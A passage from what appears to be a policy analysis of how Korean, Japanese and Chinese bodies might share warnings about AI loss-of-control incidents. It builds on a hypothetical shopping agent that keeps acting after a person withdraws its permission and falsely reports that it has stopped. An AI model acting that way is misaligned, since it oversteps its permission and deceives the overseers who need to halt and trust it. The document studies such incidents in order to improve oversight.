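| Japanese ministries, table of 21 risks | No clear entry |
| Japan AISI, evaluation guide | Evasion of safeguards, or seizure of permissions |
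| Chinese industry pledge, July 2025 | No category, because nobody abused the system |

An analyst who searched these companies' records for "loss of control" might find nothing, even if every company had suffered the same failure.

The Korean institute could contact its Japanese counterpart, which it knows from the network and from direct meetings. Neither is required to pass on such a warning. The Japanese institute would have good reason to take it seriously, because its guide lists automated buying and selling as a high-risk task that people must be able to stop. The institute also plans to collect information on AI incidents and share it within government. But it would still have to find the Osaka supermarket, and Japan's AI law doesn't require a shop to tell anyone which model it uses.

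China's filing system might make the Shanghai service easier to find, since companies register many public AI services before launch. The difficulty is getting the warning to the Chinese regulator. The Korean institute can't send it through the network, because China isn't a member. It could write to CnAISDA or directly to the regulator, but no agreed procedure specifies what to include or requires a reply.

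The model's developer has the strongest reason to warn all three companies, and could do so quickly if it sold access to the model. If it released the weights openly, it may not know who its users are, but it could post a public notice if the retailer had told it what happened. No one in this example is clearly required to tell anyone abroad, and the Osaka supermarket might well learn about the fault from the news or from its own customers.

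### Talks that include China

Korea, Japan and China all nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, so their experts already work on a shared account of the risk. The report appears about once a year and reviews published evidence, so it cannot provide urgent warnings.

Direct contact between the region's institutes is less consistent. Japan AISI's list of the governments and bodies it exchanged views with in the year to March 2026 includes Korea, the United States, Malaysia and Malta, but not China. The three countries' engineering academies have a joint project, but it isn't a government channel for frontier risk.

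The clearest official agreement on control between the United States and China is a narrow one from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not cover how either government would warn the other about a commercial model. Beijing's rejection of American calls for a slowdown in September 2026 suggests that a broader agreement is not close.

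China has proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang presented the idea in Shanghai in July 2025, emphasizing wider access to AI, especially for developing countries. The organization could relay warnings about frontier systems if its members agreed.

One of three scenarios in the Korean institute's *Third AI Safety Forecast Report* (2026) is geopolitical fragmentation, in which each government treats AI safety as a matter of national security and these channels narrow. The institute recommends keeping practical channels open despite the rivalry. The report maps how often words appear together in news coverage, which is a weak basis for prediction, but its advice would be sensible in any of the three scenarios.

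### How much the missing categories matter

It is reasonable to blame the missing categories for poor cooperation, because institutes can't compare incidents that companies have filed under refunds, technical faults and harmful content. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University, also found no established definition of AI loss of control (失控) in Chinese writing. It distinguishes two meanings: a system no longer follows rules or human wishes, or people can no longer manage the system. The retailer's agent fits both, but a company that recognised only one meaning could classify a milder case differently from another company.

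The problem also exists outside China. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the US-based Institute for Security and Technology, describes large gaps in how technologists and policymakers understand the risk.

Baek and colleagues note that no settled taxonomy existed for sensitive-data risks in agents. The Korean and Singaporean institutes started with three categories from earlier research and added more after seeing how the agents failed. If two institutes can agree on categories during a single project, a lack of shared categories is probably not what stops them from cooperating on loss of control.

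Lack of access is a more serious obstacle, because the Korean institute can't compare the early versions of a Korean and a Japanese model if it receives neither. Trade secrets also limit what it can share about the models it does test. The report on the Korea–Singapore exercise calls the models A, B and C, so an Osaka supermarket couldn't tell from it whether its supplier's model was one of them. An anonymous warning is of little use to a customer, although companies might refuse to take part if institutes named them.

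A government that discovers how a model breaks into networks has an obvious reason to keep the details from a rival, since they could help an attacker. The shopping agent's behaviour is much less sensitive. Korea could tell China that a particular open-weight model had ignored a withdrawn permission without revealing anything of military value, so security rivalry alone doesn't explain why no channel exists for such warnings.

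The missing legal duty is the biggest gap in the retailer's case. If every company in the table added "loss of control" to its list, the retailer's staff would be more likely to recognise the event, and an analyst could find it later. But the retailer could still keep quiet, the Korean institute would have no right to the records, and the Shanghai service would be no better informed.

Categories matter most when someone in customer service first decides whether to issue a refund or call the safety team. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests borrowing a method from intelligence agencies, which agree in advance on observable signs of trouble and then watch for them. For the shopping agent, two signs would be enough to begin with: it acts after a person has withdrawn its permission, or it falsely reports that it has stopped. A regulator could require the retailer to report either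 sign, even if the retailer's own code never mentioned loss of control.
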